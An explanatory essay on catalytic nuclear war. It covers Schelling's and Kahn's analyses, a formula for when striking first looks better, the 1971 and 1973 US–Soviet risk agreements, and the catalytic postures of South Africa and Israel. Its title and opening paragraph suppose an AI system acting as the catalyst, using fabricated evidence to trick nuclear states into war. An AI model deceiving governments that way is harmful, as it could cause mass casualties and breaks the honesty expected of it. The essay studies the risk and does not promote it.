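# Catalytic Nuclear War: How a Third Party Could Start One, and Whether an AI Could Be That Party

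## What catalytic war means and where the idea came from

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off, hoping to escape the consequences. The third party, or catalyst, could be a government, an armed group, a single person or, in the newest version of the idea, an AI system. In the nuclear case, the catalyst makes at least one of two nuclear-armed states believe that the other has attacked or is about to, and relies on them to fight each other with their own weapons. American strategists worked on the problem around 1960, when experts expected a dozen or more countries to follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in building nuclear weapons. Nobody has started a nuclear war this way, and by the 1980s many specialists doubted that anybody could. AI has revived interest in the question, including in work by the political scientist James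 Johnson, because software can now easily produce the sort of false evidence that a Cold War catalyst might have needed a submarine to create.

The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being consumed. A chemical catalyst only speeds up reactions that could happen anyway, and a catalytic war likewise needs two states that already fear each other and have the means to act on that fear. The third party that starts the war also hopes to come through it intact, as a catalyst by definition does in a reaction. Much of the later scepticism was about whether a small country could start a nuclear war between much larger powers and escape unharmed.

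### Wars that look similar

An accidental war starts without anyone intending it, when a radar fault or a misread order frightens governments into fighting. The political scientist Robert Jervis used a wider category, inadvertent war, for wars that states could have avoided "without sacrificing the states' core values". A catalytic war is usually inadvertent in that sense for both belligerents, but the catalyst starts it deliberately.

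Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. It is a belligerent's reason for attacking, so it can occur in either an accidental or a catalytic war. A catalyst who fakes the signs of a coming attack is counting on the deceived side to pre-empt.

Catalytic war is most easily confused with a belligerent's own false flag, an attack or staged incident arranged so that someone else takes the blame. A catalyst may well use a false flag, but so may a state that wants a war and needs an excuse. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had recently left the RAND Corporation to found the Hudson Institute, described the second case in *Some Problems in the Near Future* (Kahn, 1962). He wrote that large powers dislike looking like aggressors, and that a small power without nuclear weapons hardly looks dangerous enough to justify an attack. Once the small power has nuclear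 missiles, he argued, the large one can arrange or fake the firing of a missile and then disarm its victim with general approval. Kahn called these "arranged accidents". They involve deception and a nuclear pretext, but the deceiver is one of the two combatants and expects to win.

Some writers use "catalytic war" more loosely. *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability* (Roberts, 2000) describes the Cold War fear of catalytic wars as the fear that fighting between allies of the superpowers might escalate until it engulfed the superpowers themselves, even if nobody intended it. The distinction matters for reading the sceptics, since someone can expect allies to drag a superpower into a war and still doubt that anyone could trick it into one.

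### Schelling and Kahn

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, took up the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) starts from novels, because novelists had so far been more explicit in public than analysts about how a nuclear war might begin. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples and someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv. American and British gestures towards Cairo lead to the bombing of Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. The survivors later conclude that the retaliation was a mistake. Schelling thought the plot too easy, partly because Shute's Russians and Chinese were already eager for a war.

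Schelling objected that the whole genre left out the link between the accident and the war. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." An accident, a false alarm or a piece of third-party mischief can trigger a decision, but somebody still has to make it, and that person will be weighing what happens if they wait. So the remedy is both to prevent accidents and to make it safe for a frightened leader with bad information to do nothing for a while.

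This makes the catalyst less important than one might expect. For Schelling, a meteor on a radar screen, a deranged officer and a scheming dictator all pose much the same problem, and the answer depends more on the two arsenals than on who caused the scare. He thought communication could help. After an accident or possible mischief, each superpower could tell the other what it knew and ask it to take no action until the situation was clearer, an idea that later appeared in US–Soviet agreements. He also worried about the hours after a scare. If both sides have gone on extraordinary alert, neither wants to relax first, and another misunderstanding is then both more likely to happen and more likely to seem significant. A catalyst whose first attempt caused only a scare would therefore have better conditions for a second attempt.

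Kahn was more interested in the catalyst. His passage on "catalytic and anonymous war" is the last in a list of ten dangers he expected if nuclear weapons spread widely. Many nations could then aggravate an existing crisis, or start a war between two other powers, for their own purposes. He asked what a nation should do if missiles from Polaris-type submarines (Polaris was the American missile submarine of the day) destroyed two of its cities. Several countries might own such submarines, and the wreckage would presumably not show whose missiles they were.

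Kahn then added that an obvious suspect makes the attack safer for the catalyst, because the victim already has someone to blame. On this reasoning, the best target is a state with one conspicuous enemy, and the best moment is just after that enemy has made threats. Kahn also saw that the catalyst need not be a state. Suitcase bombs would let private groups provoke a war between two nations, and elsewhere in the list he imagined a weapon priced at about $100,000, which a fanatic with middle-class savings could afford. He guessed that the world had thirty or forty years before its system reached breaking point.

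The idea had its own academic literature by then. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) was an eighteen-page article in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*, whose editorial board included Schelling.

### The Nth country, inside and outside RAND

The idea of catalytic war grew out of the Nth-country problem, the dangers added by each further state that acquires nuclear weapons, since any such state could in principle be the catalyst. Just after France tested its first bomb, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty tried to estimate how many countries could acquire nuclear weapons. Doty (1960), in *The Role of Smaller Powers*, drew on a 1958 study by scientists working under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They had concluded that twelve nations, including France, could start a successful weapons programme in the near future and that eight more could follow shortly. The twenty included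 Belgium, Hungary, Sweden and Australia. Doty thought at least six others would be ready within a decade.

Albert Wohlstetter was a RAND analyst best known for his work on the vulnerability of American bombers. In a 1961 article on nuclear sharing in NATO, he observed with some irony that new nuclear powers tend to see proliferation as a problem that begins with the next country after themselves, or "N+1" (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). Wohlstetter thought the problem began with the Nth country itself, friendly or not. But he doubted that small arsenals could do what some of their advocates wanted, and argued in 1968 that the arsenals' technical defects limited their use for "triggering one major power against the other".

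RAND, a research corporation that did much of its work for the US Air Force, contributed the analysis of vulnerability. Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically produce a stalemate. He argued that deterrence has stringent requirements, and that a force an enemy can destroy on the ground deters much less than its size suggests. Such a force also gives a catalyst an opening, since its owner has reason to use it in a hurry. Kahn worked at RAND too, and Schelling spent 1959–60 there.

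The wider arms control debate contributed forecasts of how many countries would become nuclear powers, and a strong suspicion that the weapons themselves were the danger. Writing from the left, Goldstein and Miller said in *Accidental War* that there were no experts on the subject, only students reading newspapers and RAND reports "with more or less vivid imaginations". They expected the probability of accidental war to rise as arsenals grew. They opened with an alert of 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis. A key electronic system had failed at the North American air defence command, and for four minutes it seemed possible that the United States was under nuclear attack. Crews rushed bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs onto runways around the world. The commander of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president.

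Both camps could claim that episode. Critics could say, correctly, that it showed warning systems fail at the worst moments. It also fits Schelling's account rather well, because the machine produced an alarm and a person decided not to start a war over it. The two sides disagreed mainly about what to do next. Critics wanted fewer weapons. Schelling replied that a smaller force might be more vulnerable, that a vulnerable force makes both its owner and the enemy jumpy, and that good communications and control cost money. He allowed that arms control could help, for instance by letting observers verify during a crisis that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. But nobody could judge from the number of warheads how easily a third party could start a war.

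### When striking first looks better

Schelling set out his argument about pre-emption in words, and it translates into a short formula. Suppose a government sees signs of a coming attack and must either strike now or wait. Let F be the cost to it of a war it starts itself, S the cost of a war the enemy starts, and q the chance, as the government believes it, that the enemy will attack if it waits. Count peace as costing nothing. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages out at q × S. Striking first therefore looks better once

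q × S > F, or in other words q > F/S.

With F = 60 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.6. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 50% should wait, because the expected loss is 50 from waiting and 60 from striking. At 70%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 70 and striking looks better, though the leader's estimate of 70% could be quite wrong.

F is lower than S because a first strike destroys weapons that would otherwise land on the attacker. A secure second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so its owner can wait before deciding. Schelling's examples were missiles in hardened underground sites, mobile missiles, missiles on submarines and bombers kept in the air. If the enemy has such a force, striking first saves very little, and F rises towards S. With F at 95, the threshold rises to 0.95. The leader who believes there is a 70% chance of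 attack then expects a loss of 95 from striking and 70 from waiting, and so waits.

Having a secure force of your own lowers S, the denominator of the fraction, because suffering the enemy's first strike is less bad if it can't disarm you. With F still at 60, a fall in S from 100 to 80 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. The formula leaves out a further benefit. The enemy knows that you can safely wait, so it has less fear of a hasty attack from you and less reason to launch one itself. Schelling called this double security.

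A country that builds up its capacity to strike first raises the enemy's S. With F at 60, raising S from 100 to 120 lowers the enemy's threshold to 0.5. The build-up may discourage a calculated attack in calm times, but it makes waiting look worse once the enemy believes an attack is coming.

An early warning system is the other way to protect a force. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, command centres report them to leaders, and the leaders launch before the incoming missiles arrive. In 1960 the Americans were hoping for radar, infrared sensors on satellites and a "bomb-alarm" network that would instantly report nuclear explosions on American soil. Schelling pointed out that if a force depends on a few minutes' warning and the warning might be false, its owner must either launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose the force. Spending money on weapons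 that can survive without warning avoids that choice. Schelling also argued that even if bombers on airborne alert have more accidents than bombers on the ground, they may make war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely in the air has less need to act on ambiguous evidence.

A catalyst is trying to push q over the threshold, and we can calculate how strong the evidence would have to be. In a quiet year, a government might put the chance of imminent attack at 1%. To move rationally from 1% past 60%, it would need evidence about 150 times more likely to appear if an attack were coming than if it weren't. In a bad crisis, starting from 20%, evidence six times more likely would be enough. With secure forces and a threshold of 95%, the figures would be roughly 1,900 and 76. These results seem to support both Kahn's remark about aggravating an existing crisis and Schelling's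 preoccupation with how the forces were built.

Two things make the catalyst's task easier than those figures suggest. Each side's q depends partly on its guess about the other's, so a catalyst who visibly frightens one government also goes some way towards frightening the other. Peace may also count as less than zero, because a leader who thinks war is coming sooner or later will see a disadvantage in waiting even if today's alarm is false. On the other hand, the formula treats the choice as now or never. In practice, waiting an hour often brings better information, and secure forces allow a leader to wait.

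### Why many strategists came to think it unworkable

The standard later treatment is Henry Rowen's chapter in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), the report of a Harvard project on avoiding nuclear war, edited by Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye. Rowen, an economist, had worked with Wohlstetter at RAND in the 1950s on the vulnerability of American bomber bases. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, he did not think a catalytic nuclear war between the superpowers was very likely, whether it began with a dispute involving a third country or with a terrorist organisation. He saw a clear common interest between Washington and Moscow. That interest matters a lot to a catalyst's chances, because both governments, though enemies, would badly want to find out if they had been tricked.

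Since 1960, both superpowers had spread their weapons across land, air and sea. Richard Betts, writing in the same volume, argued that a pre-emptive strike therefore carried a high risk of national suicide whoever went first, which is the case where F is close to S. According to the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, almost all military analysts agreed that switching from bombers to missiles in the early and mid-1960s had made the world safer, because missiles were then much less vulnerable and less prone to accidents.

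Moscow also seemed to have time to check before responding. Stephen Meyer, a specialist on Soviet forces, reported in the Harvard volume that no Soviet strategic bombers stood on alert and that most of the Soviet military machine was "not geared up to go to war at a moment's notice". A provocation aimed at Moscow would have met a slow-moving system under the Politburo's firm control.

The catalyst would also put itself in danger. Fallout crosses borders, and by the mid-1980s people were discussing nuclear winter, a global catastrophe from which no bystander could expect to be safe. Even a failed attempt could be fatal, because if either superpower worked out who was responsible, at least one of them, and possibly both, would retaliate. The states best equipped to carry out Kahn's submarine attack were the ones with the most to lose from it. There were also far fewer candidates than Doty's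 list implied. The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build the bomb would build it, but Wohlstetter pointed out in a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, that only three more countries had tested a nuclear explosive in the 22 years after Britain's first test.

These are good arguments, but each depends on an assumption. The argument about fallout and revenge applies only to a catalyst that wants to survive and expects to be found out, so it has little force against a group that welcomes catastrophe. The argument about secure forces assumes that governments can still use them after being hit. The journalist Daniel Ford disputed that in *The Button*, which the same review discussed. He reported that American command and control depended largely on commercial communications networks, with relay stations in vulnerable places. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution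 told him that the vulnerability of the command system left American strategic forces "primed to go—massively". If they were right, a first strike might kill the people who give the submarines their orders even though the submarines would survive, and governments would again be under pressure to act quickly.

The Harvard volume also treated hasty decisions as an unsolved problem. Paul Bracken's chapter put the chance of a purely accidental war, from equipment failure or an unauthorised launch, at close to zero. But he found that the chance of a panicked pre-emptive strike in a crisis had been rising steadily since the mid-1970s, as Mann (1987) noted in *Hawks, Doves And Owls*, a review for *Peace Magazine*. Meyer warned that no Westerner could predict how the Soviets would react to a nuclear strike, wherever it came from.

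Schwartz and Derber (1989), in *The Nuclear Seduction*, went further and argued that the debate over force postures was misdirected, because the details of the arms race had made little difference to the risk of war since at least the mid-1960s. They thought the danger came from leaders who knowingly ran nuclear risks during conflicts in the Third World. This probably gives Schelling too little credit, since they took for granted the security he had been asking for. But their argument does identify the conditions in which a catalyst would have been most likely to succeed, with two governments already in a confrontation, each prepared to run some risk of nuclear war and expecting the worst of the other.

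So the sceptics had a strong case about a plot launched outside a crisis against two superpowers with large, well-hidden arsenals. Their case is weaker during a crisis, and weaker still for neighbouring states with small arsenals and only a few minutes' warning.

### The four steps

Arguments about catalytic war go wrong when people treat it as a single event. For one to happen, four things have to happen in order:

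1. The provocation happens.
2. Blame falls on the wrong state.
3. The victim retaliates against that state.
4. The fighting becomes nuclear.

The third step includes a government that strikes because it wrongly believes an attack is already on its way. The overall chance is the product of the four, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already occurred:

P(catalytic nuclear war) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3).

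If, to use invented numbers, each of the first three steps has a 50% chance given the steps before it and the last has a 10% chance, the chance that all four happen is 1.25%. A severe crisis raises the last three chances together, because it makes a false accusation more believable, retaliation more likely and escalation harder to stop. If the first step stays at 50% but the next two rise to 80% and the last to 30%, the total is 9.6%, nearly eight times as high. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Ten independent tries at 1.25% each give about a 12% chance that at least one succeeds, although a catalyst whose victims identify it after the first try may not get a second.

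Different provocations are hard at different steps. Kahn's anonymous submarine attack is very hard to carry out, but if it succeeds, the victim has already lost cities to nuclear weapons and the fourth step is easy. A forged message or a staged border incident takes almost no effort at the first step, but two governments must then be deceived and escalate all the way to a nuclear exchange.

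## The Soviet proposal of 1970 and the agreements that followed

Schelling's advice that each superpower should tell the other what it knew after a suspicious incident assumed a quick means of communication, which they did not have in 1960. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a Direct Communications Link, soon known as the hotline. It was a teleprinter circuit, not a telephone line. Written messages left less room for mistranslation and gave the reader time to think. They travelled in cipher by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The memorandum obliged each government to keep its end working and to get incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it did not oblige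 either government to send any.

The hotline had an early test during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and for a while the American government did not know who was responsible. Soviet warships were also in the Mediterranean. Israel then told the Americans that its forces had attacked by mistake, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were heading to the scene only to investigate. This short written message addressed the most obvious way the Soviets could have misread the American response to a third party's attack.

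### What Moscow proposed

Soviet negotiators raised attacks by third parties in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and moved to Vienna the following April. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation, and Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American one. A footnote to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation* (1970) quotes his telegram of 30 April on Semenov's requests. Most of these concerned accidental and unauthorised launches, but Semenov also asked for measures to make "the outbreak of war through provocative attack by a third party" less likely.

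Semenov mentioned only one concrete measure, a geographical limit on patrols by missile submarines. Kahn's anonymous attacker had also used submarines. If both superpowers kept theirs out of certain waters, a missile fired from those waters would probably belong to someone else. But such a limit could also have kept American submarines further from Soviet shores, which is perhaps the likelier reason for Semenov's interest.

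American officials took "third party" to mean China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, show some American officials speculating that the Soviet Union might attack Chinese nuclear facilities. In August 1969, a Soviet embassy official had asked a State Department officer over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack.

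In early July 1970 Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert in Vienna. According to John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), the note proposed that the two sides act together to prevent a provocative attack if either discovered plans for one, and retaliate together against the guilty country if they were too late to prevent it.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, raised the note with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 9 July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger said the note seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" against countries that had committed provocative acts. He expected no undue problem with the technical side, meaning ways for the two governments to notify each other. But he had difficulty with the political side, because some of the cooperation Moscow had in mind would significantly change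 the postwar international order.

Dobrynin immediately backed away from the clause. He said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording and that he had doubted it himself because people might read too much into it. Moscow would drop the clause if necessary, he said, but it was politically important to the Soviet Union to have some agreement on provocative attack.

### Why Washington refused

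The Americans had been wary even before the concert. In May, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, the delegation had revised a draft statement on instructions "in order to avoid any implication of possible establishment of joint systems" for accidental or unauthorised launches. The United States was willing to exchange information but didn't want a shared system.

The United States rejected the proposal mainly because of China. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Kissinger treats the offer as an attempt to enlist the United States against Peking, and Smith also describes it as aimed at China in *Doubletalk* (1980). Nixon was then looking for an opening to Peking, and Kissinger flew there secretly a year later. A joint pledge to punish provocateurs would probably have ended that effort, and it might have looked to the Chinese like American consent to the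 Soviet strike they feared.

The United States also had to consider its allies. Britain and France had nuclear weapons, so a pact against third nuclear powers could in principle cover them. The other members of NATO relied on an American promise to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, and would have wondered whether the United States would keep it after becoming the Soviet Union's partner in nuclear retaliation.

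The refusal was less abrupt than the memoirs make it sound. On 9 July 1970, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon had read Semenov's paper "with the greatest care" and thought the matter too important politically for SALT. He suggested handling it at a higher level, as part of a broader understanding on fundamental issues. Dobrynin evaded the point and offered to discuss the Middle East. Kissinger was probably using the Soviet interest to move the conversation towards a summit, which he wanted for other reasons, but he had not completely rejected the proposal.

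The Soviet plan might have made catalytic war less likely, since a public promise to retaliate jointly would have made revenge on a catalyst more certain. But the threat would work only if the victims could identify the catalyst, and joint retaliation against the wrong country would also have been a disaster. The clause on prevention was worse because it would have let either superpower claim to have discovered a third country's plans and call on the other to help stop them, giving both a reason to fabricate evidence. The Americans had good reason to worry about that, given what Soviet officials had been asking about China the year before.

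### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

Smith's team and the Soviets kept the technical half of the subject in their talks. On 30 September 1971, eleven weeks after Nixon announced that he would visit China, the two foreign ministers signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War and a second agreement to move the hotline onto satellites.

The first article of the risk agreement commits each side to maintaining its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its own weapons. The next two articles matter most after a suspicious event.

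- **After an unexplained detonation.** The parties must notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon", if it could create a risk of nuclear war. If the weapon belongs to one of them, the owner must try to disarm or destroy it before it does damage.
- **After an unexplained radar contact.** The parties must notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Again the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of war between them.

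Another article covers planned missile launches, and a further one covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. In such incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation and may ask the other for information, but the other has no duty to answer. The agreement does not require a government to wait for a reply before it retaliates, and each side judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report.

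The text does not mention third countries, but the word "unexplained" covers them, since a bomb planted by an unknown party is an unexplained incident. In 1985 the two governments signed a common understanding clarifying that the duties extend to incidents involving unknown or unauthorised groups, including terrorists. Moscow thus got the agreement it had sought on provocative attack, in terms that could not be described as an alliance.

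At the Moscow summit of May 1972 the two countries signed a statement of Basic Principles, in which they disclaimed any special rights in world affairs. According to the text circulated at the United Nations, the development of their relations was "not directed against third countries and their interests". But the Soviets still wanted a larger agreement, and that same month they gave Kissinger a draft treaty under which the superpowers would renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. In *Years of Upheaval* (1982) Kissinger explains that he disliked the draft because it would have undermined NATO's threat to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons, and left Moscow freer to deal with China. He brought in a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, who did much of the redrafting in secret. Over about a year they replaced the promise not to use nuclear weapons with a set of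 promises about how the two countries would conduct themselves.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the resulting Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. The American briefing reproduced by CVCE (2003), a European documentation centre, described the diplomacy behind it as a search for principles of conduct between the two powers and "in their relations to third countries". The agreement's fourth article obliges the two governments to begin "urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the danger whenever a risk of nuclear conflict appears, including a risk that arises from relations between other countries. This is the closest the superpowers came to a rule for catalytic war, though the agreement has no specific rule for a detonation or a radar contact. Other articles protect the right of self-defence and each side's obligations to its allies, and let either side tell its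 allies and the United Nations about the consultations.

The agreement's first serious test came four months later, during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might have to act alone in Egypt if the Americans would not act jointly. American officials raised the alert level of their forces around the world before replying, without consulting Moscow. The two governments exchanged messages throughout, and the crisis passed within days. The agreement may have helped a little, but it did not stop either side from trying to frighten the other.

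Neither agreement has an end date, and neither party has withdrawn. Both agreements have outlasted the SALT limits on weapons. The hotline also still exists, though modern equipment has replaced the teleprinters. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the secure link between the two presidents existed but was not then in use. The two countries send routine notifications through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed to set up in 1987 and staff around the clock.

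### What a message can do

These measures do little to prevent the first of the four steps, the provocation. The safeguards on each side's own weapons could stop a catalyst from stealing or misusing them, but could not stop an attack by a third country's submarine. The measures help mostly at the second step, blame, and the third, retaliation. The 1973 duty to consult also applies at the fourth, when fighting has begun and might become nuclear, although by then the two governments would have the least reason to believe each other.

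At the second step, the weakness of a hotline is that a guilty government would deny responsibility too. Suppose a leader puts the chance that the other side is attacking at 70%, above the threshold of 60% in the earlier example. The other side sends a denial. If an innocent government would certainly deny it and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 68%:

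(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.68.

Striking first still looks better. But the sender could also do something a real attacker would find hard to do, such as keeping its bombers on the ground where the other side's satellites can see them. If an innocent government would certainly do this and a guilty one would manage it only one time in five, the estimate drops to about 32%, well below the threshold. So a hotline helps most when the sender can support its message with actions the receiver can check. Even a bare denial may allow more time, and if no further missiles arrive while the two sides are talking, that is also evidence of innocence.

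A report that arrives before the other side asks for one is more believable than an excuse made afterwards, so the 1971 duty to notify immediately is useful even though nobody can enforce it.

### Other nuclear rivals

The three agreements bind only Washington and Moscow. France signed a similar agreement on accidents with the Soviet Union in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977. The pairs of states that now look more vulnerable to a third party starting a nuclear war between them have fewer such safeguards.

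India and Pakistan signed a memorandum at Lahore in February 1999 that closely follows the 1971 text. They undertook to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war. Experts were supposed to settle the details by the middle of that year, but by then the two countries were fighting at Kargil. A 2007 agreement is narrower. It covers accidents with a country's own nuclear weapons, so it would not clearly apply to a bomb of unknown origin. The governments extended it for five years in 2012 and again in 2017, but its status since the second extension ended in 2022 is unclear.

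In practice, India and Pakistan rely on a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, the senior officers who run day-to-day operations. The two officers used it to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. In March 2022, however, the line failed at the kind of task the Lahore memorandum describes. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. India publicly admitted the mistake only two days later.

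The United States and China have no counterpart to either the 1971 or the 1973 agreement. They set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, but Chinese officials have tended to treat a call as a favour they can withhold in a dispute. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the Americans had used the hotline, it had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In August 2022, China suspended several military channels after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China agreed to restore the suspended channels in November 2023, and in November 2025 the two defence chiefs agreed to set up further channels for defusing incidents.

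## Small nuclear states that planned to draw in a superpower

A few small nuclear states planned, in an emergency, to show a friendly great power that they had nuclear weapons and might use or test them. They expected it to step in before they did either. The diplomats who negotiated the agreements of the 1970s worried instead about a third party that would hide its part in an attack. The small states' plans are probably the closest that governments have come to a deliberate catalytic strategy.

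### The catalytic posture

The political scientist Vipin Narang called this plan a "catalytic posture" in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), a study of six nuclear powers other than the superpowers. A state with this posture directs its threat at its own patron, whereas most nuclear states threaten an enemy with retaliation for a nuclear attack or with first use against a conventional invasion. Narang put South Africa in this category, along with Israel from 1966 to 1990 and Pakistan from 1986 to 1991.

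The posture is cheap because it doesn't require a secure second-strike force. The state needs only a device it can explode, a patron that badly wants to prevent that, and a way of letting the patron know about the device. In a discussion of Narang's book (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*), reviewer Alexandre Debs thought the low cost explained why states chose the posture even though Narang found that it did little to deter attacks.

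A catalytic posture is easily confused with catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two other states. In *Critical Mass*, Krepinevich (2013) thinks a third party might now do this by using cyber weapons to put false information into an early warning system. A state with a catalytic posture, by contrast, is itself in the war, or fears it soon will be, and wants help. The patron must know who sent the message for it to work, so the plan does not involve blaming the wrong state. The plan is still dangerous if the enemy also has a great-power backer, because the patron's arrival may then put two superpowers on opposite sides. That would be catalytic war in the looser sense that Roberts described.

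The patron also has more options than the small state would like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear test or strike by the small state would mean a loss of 100 units for the patron, and that there is a 30% chance of one if the patron does nothing. The patron's expected loss is then 30. If sending help means a loss of 20 but cuts the chance to 5%, the expected loss is 25, so helping is better than doing nothing. But if threatening sanctions means a loss of 5 and cuts the chance to 10%, the expected loss is only 15, and the patron does best by putting pressure on the state that asked for help.

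### South Africa's three phases

South Africa's plan is the best documented. *Apartheid and Aggression*, a study based on declassified South African files and interviews with apartheid-era officials, traces it to fear of the Soviet Union. Cuban troops and Soviet weapons began arriving in Angola in 1975, and South African forces fought there on and off until the late 1980s. The South African army could beat the forces it faced, but its leaders knew that Moscow could send far more.

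André Buys, who later chaired the working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, Armscor, described a plan that dated from April 1978 or earlier. It had three phases:

1. Keep the weapons secret and let enemies guess. An internal memo called this a "strategy of uncertainty".
2. If the military threat became too great, tell the American and British governments privately about the weapons and ask them to intervene.
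3. If that failed, explode a device underground. If the threat still remained, detonate a bomb over the ocean a thousand kilometres south of the country.

The planners also debated using nuclear weapons against troops who crossed the border, but the politicians never approved such use. The trigger for the second phase is unclear. Several officials suggested it would have been Cuban or Angolan forces entering Namibia, which South Africa then ruled.

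Jeremy Shearar, a former ambassador to the United Nations, explained that if Western governments knew a test was coming, "they would want to stop us and they would then pledge support". The foreign minister, Pik Botha, promised President Reagan that South Africa would not test a weapon without telling Washington first. As well as sounding reassuring, this promise prepared the Americans for the message that the second phase required.

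South Africa did not have enough enriched uranium for one nuclear explosion until late 1979. From then on, its engineers could have carried out a test within days of an order. An unexplained flash over the South Atlantic that year led some to suspect Israel and South Africa of a nuclear test.

The evidence has gaps because few people knew about the programme, and officials destroyed many of the papers or have kept them secret. Former officials also have a reason to play down the weapons, since giving them up helped South Africa regain its international standing. David Steward, who became chief of staff to President F. W. de Klerk, called the idea of using them for political leverage "completely cock-eyed". But we can be fairly confident that the plan existed, because Buys's account fits the internal memo and the CIA had worked out much of the logic by 1984, when it wrote that a threat to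 test would "put the United States in an awkward position".

Whether South Africa's plan would have worked is much less certain. In 1975 South Africa had invaded Angola with what its leaders took to be American encouragement. Congress then banned aid to the groups fighting there, and within weeks 36,000 Cuban troops had arrived. The South Africans concluded that the United States would not help them unless they had some leverage over it. But they had already seen signs of a nuclear test provoke international pressure. After the Soviet Union discovered a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, South Africa had to cancel the test and dismantle the site. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo that November anyway, according to the Nuclear Museum.

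Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the discussion that McAllister and colleagues published, objected that South Africa hardly had a patron. Narang had put the chance of American intervention at perhaps "only slightly higher" than zero. Narang replied that leaders in Pretoria believed the Americans would come, and that this belief explains their choice. It probably does, but that means the government based its nuclear strategy on an intervention that the United States had never promised.

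The first phase did affect the Cubans. According to *Apartheid and Aggression*, a senior Cuban official told South Africans in 2010 that the Cubans had been convinced that South African artillery had nuclear warheads. South Africa never built such warheads. Fidel Castro wrote that his troops had advanced at night, in groups of no more than 1,000, in case of a nuclear attack. Since they still advanced, the fear seems to have mostly changed how they moved.

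South Africa never began the second phase. In March 1993, de Klerk made the surprise announcement that the country had dismantled its six bombs, starting in early 1990 (Pabian, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*).

### The Israeli alert of October 1973

According to a much-repeated story, Israel did what South Africa only planned. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, and by midday on the 7th Syrian forces had taken more than half of the Golan Heights. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, spoke of the collapse of the "Third Temple", meaning Israel. *Time* reported in 1976 that the prime minister, Golda Meir, then let Dayan ready the nuclear arsenal, and that Israel assembled 13 bombs in 78 hours. In *The Samson Option* (1991), the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the war cabinet decided on 8 October to arm nuclear missiles and eight aircraft, and to tell Washington in order to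 prompt an emergency airlift of weapons. That last step would make this a catalytic strategy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's factsheet *Yom Kippur War* (2022) still presents the order for a nuclear alert as settled fact.

The main American witness is William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff. He remembers an intelligence report from between 7 and 9 October showing that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. Quandt assumed the warheads were nuclear, because the missiles were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary explosives. He doubts that any Israeli made an explicit threat. The Americans already knew that a desperate Israel might use its nuclear weapons, he wrote, and this "created a kind of blackmail potential".

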